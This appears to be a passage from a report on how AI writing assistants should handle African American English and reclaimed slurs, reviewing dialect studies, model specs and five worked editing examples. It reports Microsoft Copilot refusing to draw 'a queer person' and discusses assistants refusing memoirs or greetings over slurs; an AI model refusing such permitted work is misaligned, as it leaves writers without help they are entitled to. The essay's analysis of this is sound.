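In a larger survey, *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) asked 104 Black Americans familiar with AAE about seven scenarios, including personal and professional assistants, a customer service bot and a teaching avatar. In two of the scenarios, a model completed the user's own emails or text messages. For each of the seven, participants chose whether the model should always use SAE, always use AAE, detect the user's variety and adapt, or offer a switch. They could also say they had no preference as long as the system worked.

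Most answers favoured either Standard American English (SAE) or the switch. Respondents preferred SAE for email, and found automatic detection more acceptable for text messages than elsewhere. These two autocomplete scenarios are the closest to editing, and the difference between them suggests that people care who the recipient is. A woman might welcome African American English suggestions in a text to her cousin but be annoyed by them in an email to a landlord.

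In every scenario the model wrote something new, so none of the options was to leave the user's existing words alone. Someone who wants SAE suggestions in her email has not asked the assistant to standardise the sentences she has already written.

Sandoval and colleagues also tested how convincing the models' AAE was. They had GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 and Mixtral continue interviews and tweets by AAE speakers, and 228 Black Americans rated both these and the real continuations without knowing which were which. The rating scale ran from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

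| Statement | Real interviews | Models, interviews | Real tweets | Models, tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains AAE features | 0.18 | 0.72 to 1.18 | −0.57 | 0.57 to 0.99 |
| Sounds like something a Black American would say | 0.39 | 0.85 to 1.01 | −0.30 | 0.22 to 0.79 |
| Sounds like someone mocking AAE | −0.88 | −0.74 to −0.46 | −0.79 | −0.57 to 0.14 |

The paper concludes that the models' AAE was about as authentic as real speech. But a model whose text raters score as containing more AAE than a real interview may be exaggerating the dialect, as the paper acknowledges. The real tweets are a poor standard for comparison because raters did not think they contained AAE features. Only Llama's tweets clearly failed, with raters leaning slightly toward calling them mockery.

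Individual outputs can also be much worse than the average. Mixtral continued one interview with "real hard fo' me tuh concentrate, ya feel me?", and a rater strongly agreed that it sounded like someone making fun of Black speech. Without examples of real AAE in the prompt, the models ignored instructions, refused or lost track of the conversation, so the researchers supplied two to five examples. A user who pastes in a single message usually gives an assistant much less to work from.

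### Chatbots that answer in AAE

People who speak AAE do not necessarily want a chatbot to write it to them. In *Finding A Voice*, Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's lines in 100 ten-turn dialogues about topics such as healthcare, shopping and education, using light, medium or heavy AAE. Twelve university students who frequently used AAE rated these versions and an SAE version. Heavy AAE did worst, and the SAE version scored best on every characteristic, with especially large leads for trustworthiness and for suiting the chatbot's role.

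Heavy AAE differed from the lighter versions mainly in spelling. It averaged more than three respellings per turn meant to suggest pronunciation, and Finch and colleagues think these made it seem exaggerated and offensive. The models were prompted to play a middle-aged African American woman, but raters commented that most of them sounded like a young man.

The results were different when eight raters heard versions of the dialogues read aloud. A chatbot with an African American voice reading SAE text outscored one with a standard American voice on every characteristic. With light AAE added to the text, it still outscored the standard chatbot on warmth, similarity to the rater and willingness to engage. An accent can make a speaker sound familiar without any odd spelling, but a writing assistant produces only text.

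The raters read other people's conversations, in which the researchers had converted only the chatbot's lines to AAE. The customers and patients in the dialogues probably wrote SAE, so the chatbot was using AAE with people who had not used it first. Raters might have scored the chatbot's AAE higher if the users had also written in AAE.

### Where AAE speakers and queer-slang speakers differed

*Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment with 498 AAE speakers and 487 speakers of queer slang. Each participant watched two short videos and answered questions about details that were easy to miss, such as the colour of a woman's watch. An assistant suggested answers in SAE for one video and in AAE or queer slang, depending on the group, for the other. Participants could accept each suggestion or work out the answer themselves, and the share they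 accepted measured their reliance on the assistant.

The statistical analysis covered about 400 people in each group who had recognised the dialect or slang. The table gives the effect sizes (*d*), with positive numbers favouring the SAE assistant.

| Measure | AAE speakers | Queer-slang speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted its suggestions | 0.12 | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Trusted it | 0.19 | −0.03 (not significant) |
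| Felt satisfied | 0.20 | 0.07 (not significant) |
| Felt less frustrated | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Felt a social presence | −0.05 (not significant) | −0.23 |
| Preferred it overall | 0.44 | 0.01 (not significant) |

AAE speakers preferred the SAE assistant and trusted it more. Queer-slang speakers were split between the two assistants, finding the one that used slang more frustrating but also more like a companion. According to the paper's abstract, both groups relied more on the SAE assistant, but the result for queer-slang speakers was not statistically significant. The two groups' reliance figures, 0.12 and 0.08, are so close that the groups may not differ on reliance at all, but the gap in overall preference is far too wide to dismiss.

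Participants' comments help explain their preferences. Researchers tagged 32% of the queer-slang speakers' comments as expressing positive emotions about the slang assistant, and one participant enjoyed "being called diva". About 7% complained of exaggeration, and one pointed out that even people who use the slang don't use it constantly. Some AAE speakers found their assistant relatable, but others called it a joke or objected to AI using AAE when the programmers might not be Black. A few described the AAE itself as improper English, so they may have been judging the dialect's reputation as much as the assistant.

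The researchers made the two assistants differently, so the results don't establish that queer people are more open to hearing their slang from a machine. GPT-4 used real examples to translate suggestions into AAE, but for queer slang it imitated entertainers such as RuPaul and the drag queens Trixie and Katya. People may enjoy a drag queen's patter more than an awkward translation. Either assistant would also have seemed out of place to someone who only wanted a simple fact, such as the colour of a watch.

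These two chatbot studies are evidence against answering in dialect by default, at least in text. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* argues for a more responsive model that picks up on AAE from the conversation, because making speakers ask for it puts the burden on people whom these systems already serve badly. That argument is strong for getting the system to understand AAE, but weaker for getting it to write AAE, which many speakers don't want. Finch and colleagues suggest that people may expect SAE from software because they have rarely encountered anything else, so preferences could change.

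Nobody in either study had a text of their own at stake, so neither gives an editor a reason to standardise one.

### Where models misuse AAE

Imitations also go wrong because models use AAE features at unusual rates and in unusual places. Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, had Gemma 2, Llama 3 and GPT-4o-mini write thousands of tweets in AAE, and 1,000 interviews each in the voice of an African American man or woman from a named city. They counted seven grammatical features in these texts and in real interviews and tweets. Four of the features show how uneven the results were, in uses per 10,000 sentences:

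| Feature | Text | People | Gemma 2 | Llama 3 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ain't" | Interviews | 85 | 254 | 159 | 1 |
| | Tweets | 242 | 202 | 881 | 116 |
| Negative concord | Interviews | 515 | 188 | 231 | 23 |
| | Tweets | 250 | 72 | 267 | 205 |
| Habitual "be" | Interviews | 30 | 5 | 14 | 11 |
| | Tweets | 44 | 36 | 4 | 88 |
| Completive "done" | Interviews | 11 | 4 | 2 | 0.1 |
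| | Tweets | 14 | 13 | 66 | 3 |

A model can underuse African American English in one setting and caricature it in another. In the interviews, the models used most of the dialect's features less often than people did. In the tweets, Llama used "ain't" more than three times as often as people did, and GPT-4o-mini used habitual "be" twice as often.

The models also used dialect features with different grammatical subjects than real speakers did. In the real interviews, people often used habitual "be" after "everybody" or "people", but none of the models did in their interviews. Dunlap and McCoy call such mismatches misuse, but they did not test whether AAE speakers would reject the models' sentences, so it is safer to call most of those sentences unusual.

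The exact rates are somewhat uncertain. The researchers report that their automatic detectors were at least 96% accurate, but habitual "be" appears in only about 0.3% of the interview sentences, so a detector that never found one would be 99.7% accurate. In the main count, people used negative concord six times as often as "ain't", but in the paper's check on ten random samples of the same interviews, they used the two almost equally often. Gaps as large as the one for "ain't" in interviews, where GPT-4o-mini almost never used it, are probably real despite such errors, but smaller ones may not be.

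Average rates can also hide how erratic a model is, and a user could get no dialect in one message and a lot in the next. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, each model wrote 50 alternative next turns for each of 100 real conversations. GPT-4.1 mini used none of the five AAE features in 61 of the conversations. In a few conversations, models used at least one feature in 46 to 49 of the 50 attempts.

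Dunlap and McCoy also read samples of the generated texts. Absent fathers, poverty, gangs, and escape through basketball or the army came up repeatedly in the interviews. Some also expressed pride in Black history or a wish to mentor young people. The prompt gave the speaker's race and asked for a life story, so the stereotypes may have come more from the assigned character than from the dialect. An assistant asked to lengthen a user's story could still add such details about her childhood, and she would have to remove the ones that weren't true.

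A proofreader that only preserves dialect avoids all these problems. The woman who wrote about her father's car has already decided how often to use "be" and what to say about him.

### Reports from people who use the tools

Individual reports describe failures that experiments have not yet measured, though many of these reports concern images rather than text. In Autostraddle's *How AI Erases Queer Content*, the neuroscientist Ev Nichols describes asking Microsoft Copilot for a picture of "a queer person" and being told that it needed to talk about something else. Nichols blames a safety system that treats "queer" as off limits, probably because of its history as a slur, and says journalists at *Nature* had noticed the same problem. The article is undated but discusses the 2024 documentary *Will & Harper* as a new film.

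Her explanation is plausible, but the refusal alone does not confirm it. Image generators have their own filters, and a company may be stricter about pictures of people than about words. The report does not show that Copilot would have refused to proofread a message containing "queer", or that it still refuses to generate the picture.

*What If AI Carried Her Imagination?* (2026) describes a weekend programme in which Black girls made stories with AI. One girl asked an image generator for a rock star with "light skin", which in Black communities commonly means a Black person with a lighter complexion. The generator drew a white girl, and the learner had to ask for "an African girl" instead. Another girl asked for "darker skin" more than six times without success. A text assistant could make a similar mistake by changing "my light skin cousin" to "my white cousin", but nobody in the programme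 tested that.

In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), participants reviewed an AI tool's corrections to language about disability, not dialect or reclaimed slurs. They said some well-meant edits removed valuable details from a story or flattened the way people expressed their identity. Several also noticed explanations that did not match the revised sentences. A tool meant to protect a group can thus damage how its members describe themselves, and the same danger applies to "dyke" in the birthday greeting.

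A single report can prove that a failure happened, including one that researchers had not thought to look for. Readers can't use such reports to estimate how often failures happen, because people rarely write articles about edits that went well. The reports also seldom identify the cause, and they may be out of date because companies change their products without notice.

A writer who suspects that an assistant blocks "queer" could make her report much more useful by saving the draft, the exact request, the product name and the date. She could then repeat the request several times with "queer" and several times with a different word. If the assistant edits "my tall friend" every time and refuses "my queer friend" every time, the word "queer" is almost certainly the reason for the refusals.

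## How an assistant should edit: arguments and hard cases

The argument for preserving dialect and in-group words by default has three premises: these features carry meaning, a request permits only the changes that serve its purpose, and writers are less likely to notice when an assistant wrongly removes their voice than when it wrongly keeps it. All three hold for the text to the cousin, but a cover letter is a harder case.

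### Testing the case for preserving

The claim about meaning is the best supported, although some edits, such as changing "she at church" to "she's at church", lose only the writer's voice. But keeping the writer's words does not always get the meaning across to the reader. The cousin understands "been told you", but a landlord who knows only Standard American English (SAE) may think it is a mistake.

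The claim about requests rules out unneeded changes, but it doesn't determine which changes are unneeded. "Fix my grammar" can mean "catch my slips" or "put this in the English my boss expects". Many people who want the second say "fix my grammar" because their schools taught them to call SAE "grammar". The intended reader is often the best clue to which one they mean.

The weakest claim is that wrongly kept forms are easier to notice than wrongly removed ones. If an assistant leaves "she at church" in a message that was meant to be in SAE, the writer gets her own words back and can ask again. If it removes "been", she has to compare the two versions to find out. But this assumes that she can recognise SAE. A wrongly kept form is harder to spot for a job applicant who is unsure of SAE. She may not notice that it has survived, and an employer who rejects her over it is unlikely to tell her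 why.

A little arithmetic shows how the default should shift. Let *p* be the chance that the writer wants SAE, *K* the cost of wrongly keeping her dialect and *R* the cost of wrongly removing it. Preserving is the better bet when:

*p* · *K* < (1 − *p*) · *R*, or equivalently *p* < *R* ÷ (*R* + *K*)

Suppose that in the text to the cousin, wrongly removing the dialect is three times as bad as wrongly keeping it (*R* = 3, *K* = 1). The assistant should then keep the dialect unless the chance that she wants SAE is above 75%. In a job application, a wrongly kept form might lose her the job. If *K* rises to 9, the threshold falls to 25%. These numbers are invented, but they show how the same rule can lead the assistant to keep dialect in a family text and favour SAE in an application, without treating either variety as better English. A short note about what the assistant changed or left alone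 makes both mistakes easier to catch, which lowers both *R* and *K*.

### Do readers punish dialect?

The main objection to preserving is that readers judge people by their dialect, so an assistant that leaves it in place may hurt the writer. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, showed that language models make such judgments. They adapted a method from linguistics called the matched guise, in which listeners hear one person speak in two varieties and rate the "two" speakers. The researchers gave models tweets in African American English (AAE) and in SAE without mentioning race, and asked what job a person who says such things has. For each occupation *x*, they compared the probabilities:

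association with AAE = mean of log [ *p*(*x* | AAE text) ÷ *p*(*x* | SAE text) ]

A positive score means the model links the job more strongly with AAE than with SAE. Jobs with positive scores, such as cook and guard, tended to have less prestige and often needed no degree. Jobs linked with SAE included professor and psychologist. In a separate test with hypothetical trials, models convicted defendants more often when their statements were in AAE (68.7%) than in SAE (62.1%).

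Models trained on human feedback described Black people favourably when the researchers asked about them explicitly, but still attached negative traits to speakers of AAE. A company that tested its model only with explicit questions about race would have missed this bias.

The job test used tweets and measured associations rather than hiring decisions. A recruiter might dislike a casual tweet in any dialect, although comparing versions with the same meaning partly addresses that concern. The models tested date from 2023 or earlier.

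Later work makes it less likely that the result was peculiar to those models or to AAE. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) found that models linked speakers of regional German dialects with negative traits and showed the same bias in decisions about them. Telling the models that someone spoke a dialect increased the bias more than showing them the dialect did, whereas Hofmann and colleagues had found the worst bias when race was not mentioned. The 2026 test of side-by-side comparisons, in which AAE tweets got lower scores for positive traits, is closer to a replication in English.

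The classic evidence about human readers comes from speech. In a 1999 study by Purnell, Idsardi and Baugh, one man telephoned landlords in the San Francisco area using AAE, Chicano English or SAE. In mostly white areas, he got fewer appointments to view a flat when he used AAE or Chicano English. A written application gives a reader other clues, so the penalty may be larger or smaller in writing.

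The objection therefore holds for some texts, such as a cover letter, where an assistant has good reason to offer SAE, especially if the employer might use a language model to screen applicants. It doesn't justify standardising a message to a cousin who speaks the dialect. An assistant also has to be careful about its own judgment, because a model that associates AAE with low-status jobs may overestimate how often a writer needs to hide the dialect.

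### What writing teachers disagree about

Teachers have argued about the same choice for half a century. In 1974 the Conference on College Composition and Communication, an organisation of US writing teachers, adopted the resolution *Students' Right to Their Own Language*. It affirmed students' right to "their own patterns and varieties of language" and rejected the idea of a single acceptable American dialect. Under the accompanying explanation, teachers could still teach the forms of standard English as additional options for students who wanted to write it.

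April Baker-Bell goes further in *Linguistic Justice* (2020). She objects to teaching Black students to switch to what she calls White Mainstream English in formal situations, because this implies that their own language is unfit for anything important. When she asked Black high-school students in Detroit to respond to samples of Black Language and White Mainstream English, many attributed bad traits to the speaker who sounded like them. She wants schools to teach students about the history and grammar of Black Language and about racism against its speakers. She argues that changing how Black students talk leaves the prejudice in place and makes them responsible for avoiding it.

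Lisa Delpit gave the best-known argument on the other side in her 1988 essay *The Silenced Dialogue*. She argued that schools and employers have rules about language, which people who grow up with power learn at home. If a teacher doesn't teach those rules openly, out of respect for a child's culture, the child is still judged by them, while other children already know them. Delpit, who is Black, also wanted students to learn that the rules are arbitrary and that their home language has value. Stanley Fish took a harder line in a series of newspaper columns in 2009. He accepted that students have a right to their own language but thought a writing class should teach them another one.

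Much of the dispute depends on whether SAE protects the people who learn it. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers almost 5,000 fictitious résumés for a study published in 2004. Résumés with typically white names got about 50% more callbacks than equivalent ones with typically Black names. SAE did not protect the applicants with Black names from discrimination, which supports Baker-Bell's argument. But the researchers sent no applications in AAE, so the study does not show whether dialect would have made the discrimination worse. Delpit's argument requires only that it sometimes would.

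An assistant does not have to settle what schools should teach, because it edits one text, usually for a reader the writer has in mind, and the writer may want something different tomorrow. Neither side's argument supports converting her dialect without telling her. Baker-Bell would object to the conversion itself, and Delpit would object that a writer who receives a finished SAE letter with no explanation has learned none of the rules. If the assistant lists its changes, the writer can use the list to learn SAE or to restore her own wording.

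### When the assistant cannot know who is writing

The meaning of a reclaimed slur depends partly on who is writing. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that a model rarely knows a user's full situation, what they intend or how they will use the text later. Asking users who they are would not help much, because anyone can type "I'm a lesbian".

A rule that depends on writers' claims about their identity would be easy to cheat, but for most edits the assistant can judge by what the text does instead. In the birthday greeting, "dyke" is affectionate. If the writer turned out to be a straight man pretending to be a lesbian, the assistant would only have corrected "your" to "you're" for him. Being a lesbian wouldn't excuse a message that threatens a lesbian, because one lesbian can harass another. The assistant can therefore edit the greeting and refuse the threat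 without relying on any belief about who the writer is.

Anthropic recommends similar reasoning in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. Because Claude usually cannot verify who it is talking to, Anthropic suggests that it imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the response that would be best across all of them. If 1,000 people asked for help proofreading the birthday greeting, nearly all would probably be writing to a friend. Refusing would insult them and barely inconvenience the rest.

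An assistant also needs better evidence of a friendly purpose when it writes new material than when it edits. A user who supplies a slur already has the word, and a spellchecker could fix the sentence around it. If she asks for twenty new jokes about dykes, the assistant has to choose the targets and insults itself, with fewer of her own words to guide it. A request to "improve this" falls between the two. Making a roast of a consenting friend funnier is harmless, but making a hostile message sharper gives a harasser help that a spellchecker would not.

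Self-reference is a useful but unreliable sign of reclamation. Someone running a fake account can write "as a proud dyke" to make lesbians look ridiculous, and many friendly uses refer to other people, as the greeting does. An attack is usually easier to recognise than a reclaimed use, and community members agreed somewhat more about whether posts were derogatory than about whether they were reclaimed. The assistant should therefore start by checking for an attack and treat the writer's apparent identity as minor evidence.

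There are four broad policies to choose from once a slur appears in a draft:

| Policy | Where it works | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the word | Proofreading a friendly message or self-description | The writer hasn't considered how a wider audience will take it |
| Keep it and flag it | Text for a mixed or public audience | A warning on every message becomes a lecture |
| Ask | A request for new wording where the text could be friendly or hostile | The question delays a simple typo fix or demands proof of identity |
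| Refuse | A text that attacks or threatens someone | The assistant also refuses memoirs, jokes and greetings |

When proofreading, an assistant should keep a reclaimed slur by default. It should add a note if the writer may not know the information in it, for example that the venue may have its own rules about the word. A lesbian who uses a reclaimed slur for lesbians doesn't need a note that some people find it offensive, because she already knows.

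Asking works best when the question is about the text. An assistant asked to make "Three dykes at the corner table again tonight" friendlier could ask who will read it and how the writer knows the women. Asking "Are you a member of this community?" is more intrusive, and users can easily lie in reply. In the October 2025 version of its rules, OpenAI similarly told models, in a section about illegal activity, never to question users about their intent just to decide whether to refuse.

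Refusing to edit a message requires the strongest evidence that it is an attack, because refusal leaves a legitimate writer without help. It also stops few harassers, who can post the message unedited. The better reason to refuse is that the assistant shouldn't take part in an attack, but that reason doesn't apply when a word merely looks dangerous.

### What the companies' rules cover

OpenAI published its newest Model Spec on October 29, 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company is retiring most of its detailed style guidance and letting style adapt to what people prefer. The company has also added guidance on using earlier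 conversations and memories as context, and a default of following relevant social norms.

These changes could help the woman texting her cousin. The 2025 version called for correct grammar in models' responses and any embedded content, without specifying whose grammar counts. If the assistant remembers that she writes to her family in AAE, it could also use that to decide what to keep. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes that the guidance on context warns against overgeneralising, so the assistant should not treat her family texts as a reason to put AAE in her emails to a landlord.

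Under the default on social norms, a model could follow the norms of the two friends, who call each other dykes, or those of an office, where a colleague might complain. Greater freedom to interpret requests carries a similar risk. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) describes the aim as understanding what people want instead of following their instructions word for word. An assistant could then decide that a woman who asked for proofreading secretly wants SAE. A passage that Mowshowitz quotes warns against this, because a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces her judgment with its own. In OpenAI's example, the model can point out that a user may regret sending an angry email, but the user decides whether to send it. The same approach suits a dialect form that might lose a writer a job.

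OpenAI's 2025 version is more specific about editing. A model asked to "transform" a text, for example by translating or reformatting it, should leave alone everything the user didn't ask it to change. In a chat, it may point out other changes that seem necessary. In the example given, a user asks only for type labels on a piece of code that probably has a bug, and the model adds the labels, leaves the bug and mentions it. The equivalent for dialect would be to fix "befor", leave "she at church" and offer an SAE version. The rule also outranks the one about correct grammar, because context alone can override the grammar rule but a user has to override this one explicitly.

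How much this rule protects dialect depends on the request. It clearly applies when a user asks the model to "fix the spelling", but "make this better" permits nearly any change, and the rule doesn't specify which changes count as improvements.

The closest thing to a dialect rule in that version is about the model's own speech. In voice conversations, the model should be willing to use accents but avoid exaggeration and stereotypes. In one example, a user asks a model speaking as an old lady to put something "in a more intelligent way". The model correctly keeps the voice, but changes "What kind of features are you looking for in a backpack?" to "May I inquire about the specific features you desire in a backpack?" The example preserves the accent but treats formal wording as more intelligent, the same assumption that leads an assistant to flatten a writer's register.

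Two of the 2025 rules give conflicting guidance on slurs. One forbids hateful content targeting protected groups, including slurs, except in critical, analytical or educational contexts. Under the other, the model should comply with limited requests to translate, paraphrase or correct the grammar of a user's own text, even if the result would normally count as "restricted or sensitive", but must not add prohibited content. OpenAI reasons that the user already has the material, so transforming it adds little risk. Its examples of sensitive content are erotica and gore, and it does not make clear whether slurs qualify.

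Using "dyke" affectionately doesn't break the first rule, so the uncertainty matters mainly if a model treats every slur as hateful. Neither rule mentions reclaimed use, and the transformation rule and the advice on accents don't cover a user's written dialect. The changes announced in October 2026 don't fill those gaps. Mowshowitz compared the two versions and judged them similar in philosophy and practice, so the older rules probably still indicate what OpenAI wants.

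Anthropic's constitution gives Claude broader principles. It tells Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and notes that someone who asks for better flow in an essay probably doesn't want major changes to its content. It also warns Claude against "homogenizing or flattening the world's diversity", and against lecturing people or assuming bad intent on thin evidence. These principles support preserving a writer's dialect, but Anthropic does not apply them to dialect or reclaimed slurs. The warning about flattening could encourage caricature if a model took it as a reason to add dialect.

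Anthropic's usage policy prohibits people from using its products to harass, bully, or promote hatred or discrimination against protected groups. These prohibitions concern conduct, so they don't rule out a friendly use of "dyke", but the policy has no explicit exception for reclaimed words.

These gaps make it harder for writers to tell whether an edit was a mistake. OpenAI says a clear public target helps people tell whether a model's behaviour is a bug or a feature. If a woman asks for a spelling check and the assistant removes "been", she can point to the rule against unrequested changes. If she asks for an improvement and it removes "dyke", she cannot tell from the published rules whether the company considers that a mistake. A rule as short as "Treat dialect as the writer's grammar, and keep reclaimed words unless the text attacks someone" would give her something to cite in both cases.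 It would not guarantee good edits, partly because a document like OpenAI's describes the model and not every other layer of the product, such as monitoring.

### Five edits

The following texts are invented. The first is a neighbourhood post, which its writer asks an assistant to proofread:

> My grandmama been had that house on Tulip Street. Now the city talking about they want to tear it down. She be out there every mornning sweeping that porch like ain't nobody sent no letter. If you knew her, come thru Saterday at 10.

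The assistant should return:

> My grandmama been had that house on Tulip Street. Now the city talking about they want to tear it down. She be out there every morning sweeping that porch like ain't nobody sent no letter. If you knew her, come thru Saturday at 10.

The edit changes only "mornning" and "Saterday". "Been had" means she has owned the house for a long time and still does, but "had" alone could mean she has lost it. "Talking about" introduces what the city is saying, so "is talking about wanting to tear it down" would make a stated plan sound like a vague discussion. The edit keeps "thru" because it is a common informal spelling.

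"Knew" is hard to edit because it could suggest that the grandmother has died, though the writer may mean people who knew her years ago. It is neither a dialect feature nor a spelling mistake. The assistant should leave it and add one line: "'Knew' might make readers think she has passed. Did you mean 'know'?"

The second writer is applying for a job and asks, "Can you fix up my cover letter for this salon?"

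> I been doing hair for eleven years and I be the one they call when a client come in crying. I don't never leave nobody looking worse then they came. Your salon got the best name in Oakland and I want to learn from yall.

Here the purpose is to get hired by a stranger, and many AAE speakers want SAE in professional email. The assistant should probably put an SAE version first:

> I have been doing hair for eleven years, and I'm usually the one they call when a client comes in crying. I never leave anybody looking worse than they came in. Your salon has the best name in Oakland, and I want to learn from all of you.

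It should then say, "I used Standard English because this is a job application. Here is your own version with only the typos fixed, in case you'd rather send that":

> I been doing hair for eleven years and I be the one they call when a client come in crying. I don't never leave nobody looking worse than they came. Your salon got the best name in Oakland and I want to learn from y'all.

"Usually" preserves the habitual meaning of "I be the one they call". The SAE version also keeps the crying client, who makes the letter memorable. An assistant that wrote "I am a seasoned beauty professional with a passion for client satisfaction" would have changed the dialect and also removed what is particular to the applicant. Asking the assistant to keep her voice would help only partly, so she should still check the result.

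Someone who knows the salon might choose the second letter, since the owner may speak AAE and like it better. The assistant can't know that, so it should supply both versions instead of making the user ask for the other. If she had asked only for a spelling check, the assistant should give the second version first and offer the other.

The third text is for a festival programme. The user writes, "Tighten my drag bio."

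> Rusty Nail is a big dyke in a small mustashe. He has been the host of Toledos meanest bingo ever since 2016, he reads the front row for filth every single week, and he has never once called a number right the first time.

A good edit is:

> Rusty Nail is a big dyke in a small mustache. Host of Toledo's meanest bingo since 2016, he reads the front row for filth every week and has never called a number right the first time.

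"Reads" has its ballroom sense here, and an assistant that took it literally might write that Rusty recites obscene stories. An assistant should also leave "he" next to "dyke", because a drag king performs as a man and may use "he" on stage, whatever pronoun the performer uses elsewhere.

Biographies are usually written in the third person, so "Rusty Nail is a big dyke" does not look like self-description on its own, but the phrase "my drag bio" suggests that the user is Rusty. The user could be lying, but this would be an odd way to hurt someone, and the festival presumably knows its own performer. Because strangers will read the programme, it is reasonable to add a brief note, such as "I kept 'dyke'. You may want to check whether the festival has a language policy." If a festival employee pasted in the biography and asked for the same edit, the assistant should still keep the word and suggest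 that Rusty approve the final text.

The fourth writer asks an assistant to tighten a passage from a memoir. She spelled out the slur, and the assistant should leave it spelled out. Brackets replace the slur in both versions shown here.

> I was fourteen when Mr. Haskell leaned over the counter and called my father a [n-word], in the exact same voice that he always used for asking us if we wanted a bag. My father payed for the nails. He didn't say nothing till we got to the truck, and then he said, "Don't you never tell your mama."

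The assistant could return:

> I was fourteen when Mr. Haskell leaned over the counter and called my father a [n-word], in the same voice he used to ask if we wanted a bag. My father paid for the nails. He didn't say nothing till we got to the truck. Then he said, "Don't you never tell your mama."

The slur has to stay, because the passage depends on how calmly Mr. Haskell says it. If the writer had masked the word, the assistant should have kept the mask, because she decides how much of it to print.

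The father's negative concord is part of a quotation, so it has to stay. "He didn't say nothing" is narration, and the rest of the narration would pass as SAE. The writer may have slipped, or she may be using her childhood voice. Tightening the passage doesn't require changing the sentence, so the assistant can leave it and ask whether the shift is deliberate, preferably after reading more of the memoir, where a pattern would show whether it is.

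The last user pastes in a post about a real person, whose name is changed here, and writes, "Fix the grammar. I'm putting this up anonymously."

> Everybody at Lakeside should know Dana Whitfield is a dyke and she coaches the girls swim team. Ask yourself why. Practise is Tuesdays at 4.

The assistant should not return a corrected version. The post singles Dana out for her sexuality, hints that she is a danger to children and tells readers when to find her. It could also out her. A suitable reply is: "I won't edit this, because it targets Dana for being gay and tells people where she'll be. If something specific happened at practice, I can help you report it to the school."

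Replacing the slur would make matters worse. "Dana Whitfield is a lesbian who coaches the girls' swim team" would pass a filter that only looked for slurs, but the accusation remains and now looks respectable enough for a parents' newsletter.

The assistant should still refuse to correct the post, because better grammar would make the accusation more credible and a user with a genuine concern still has the offer of help with a report. The user asked only for grammar, a spellchecker would fix "practise", and a refusal will not keep the post offline, so the refusal prevents less harm than it otherwise would. The answer would be the same if the user added, "It's fine, I'm a lesbian too," because Dana would face the same accusation and the same strangers at the pool on Tuesday.
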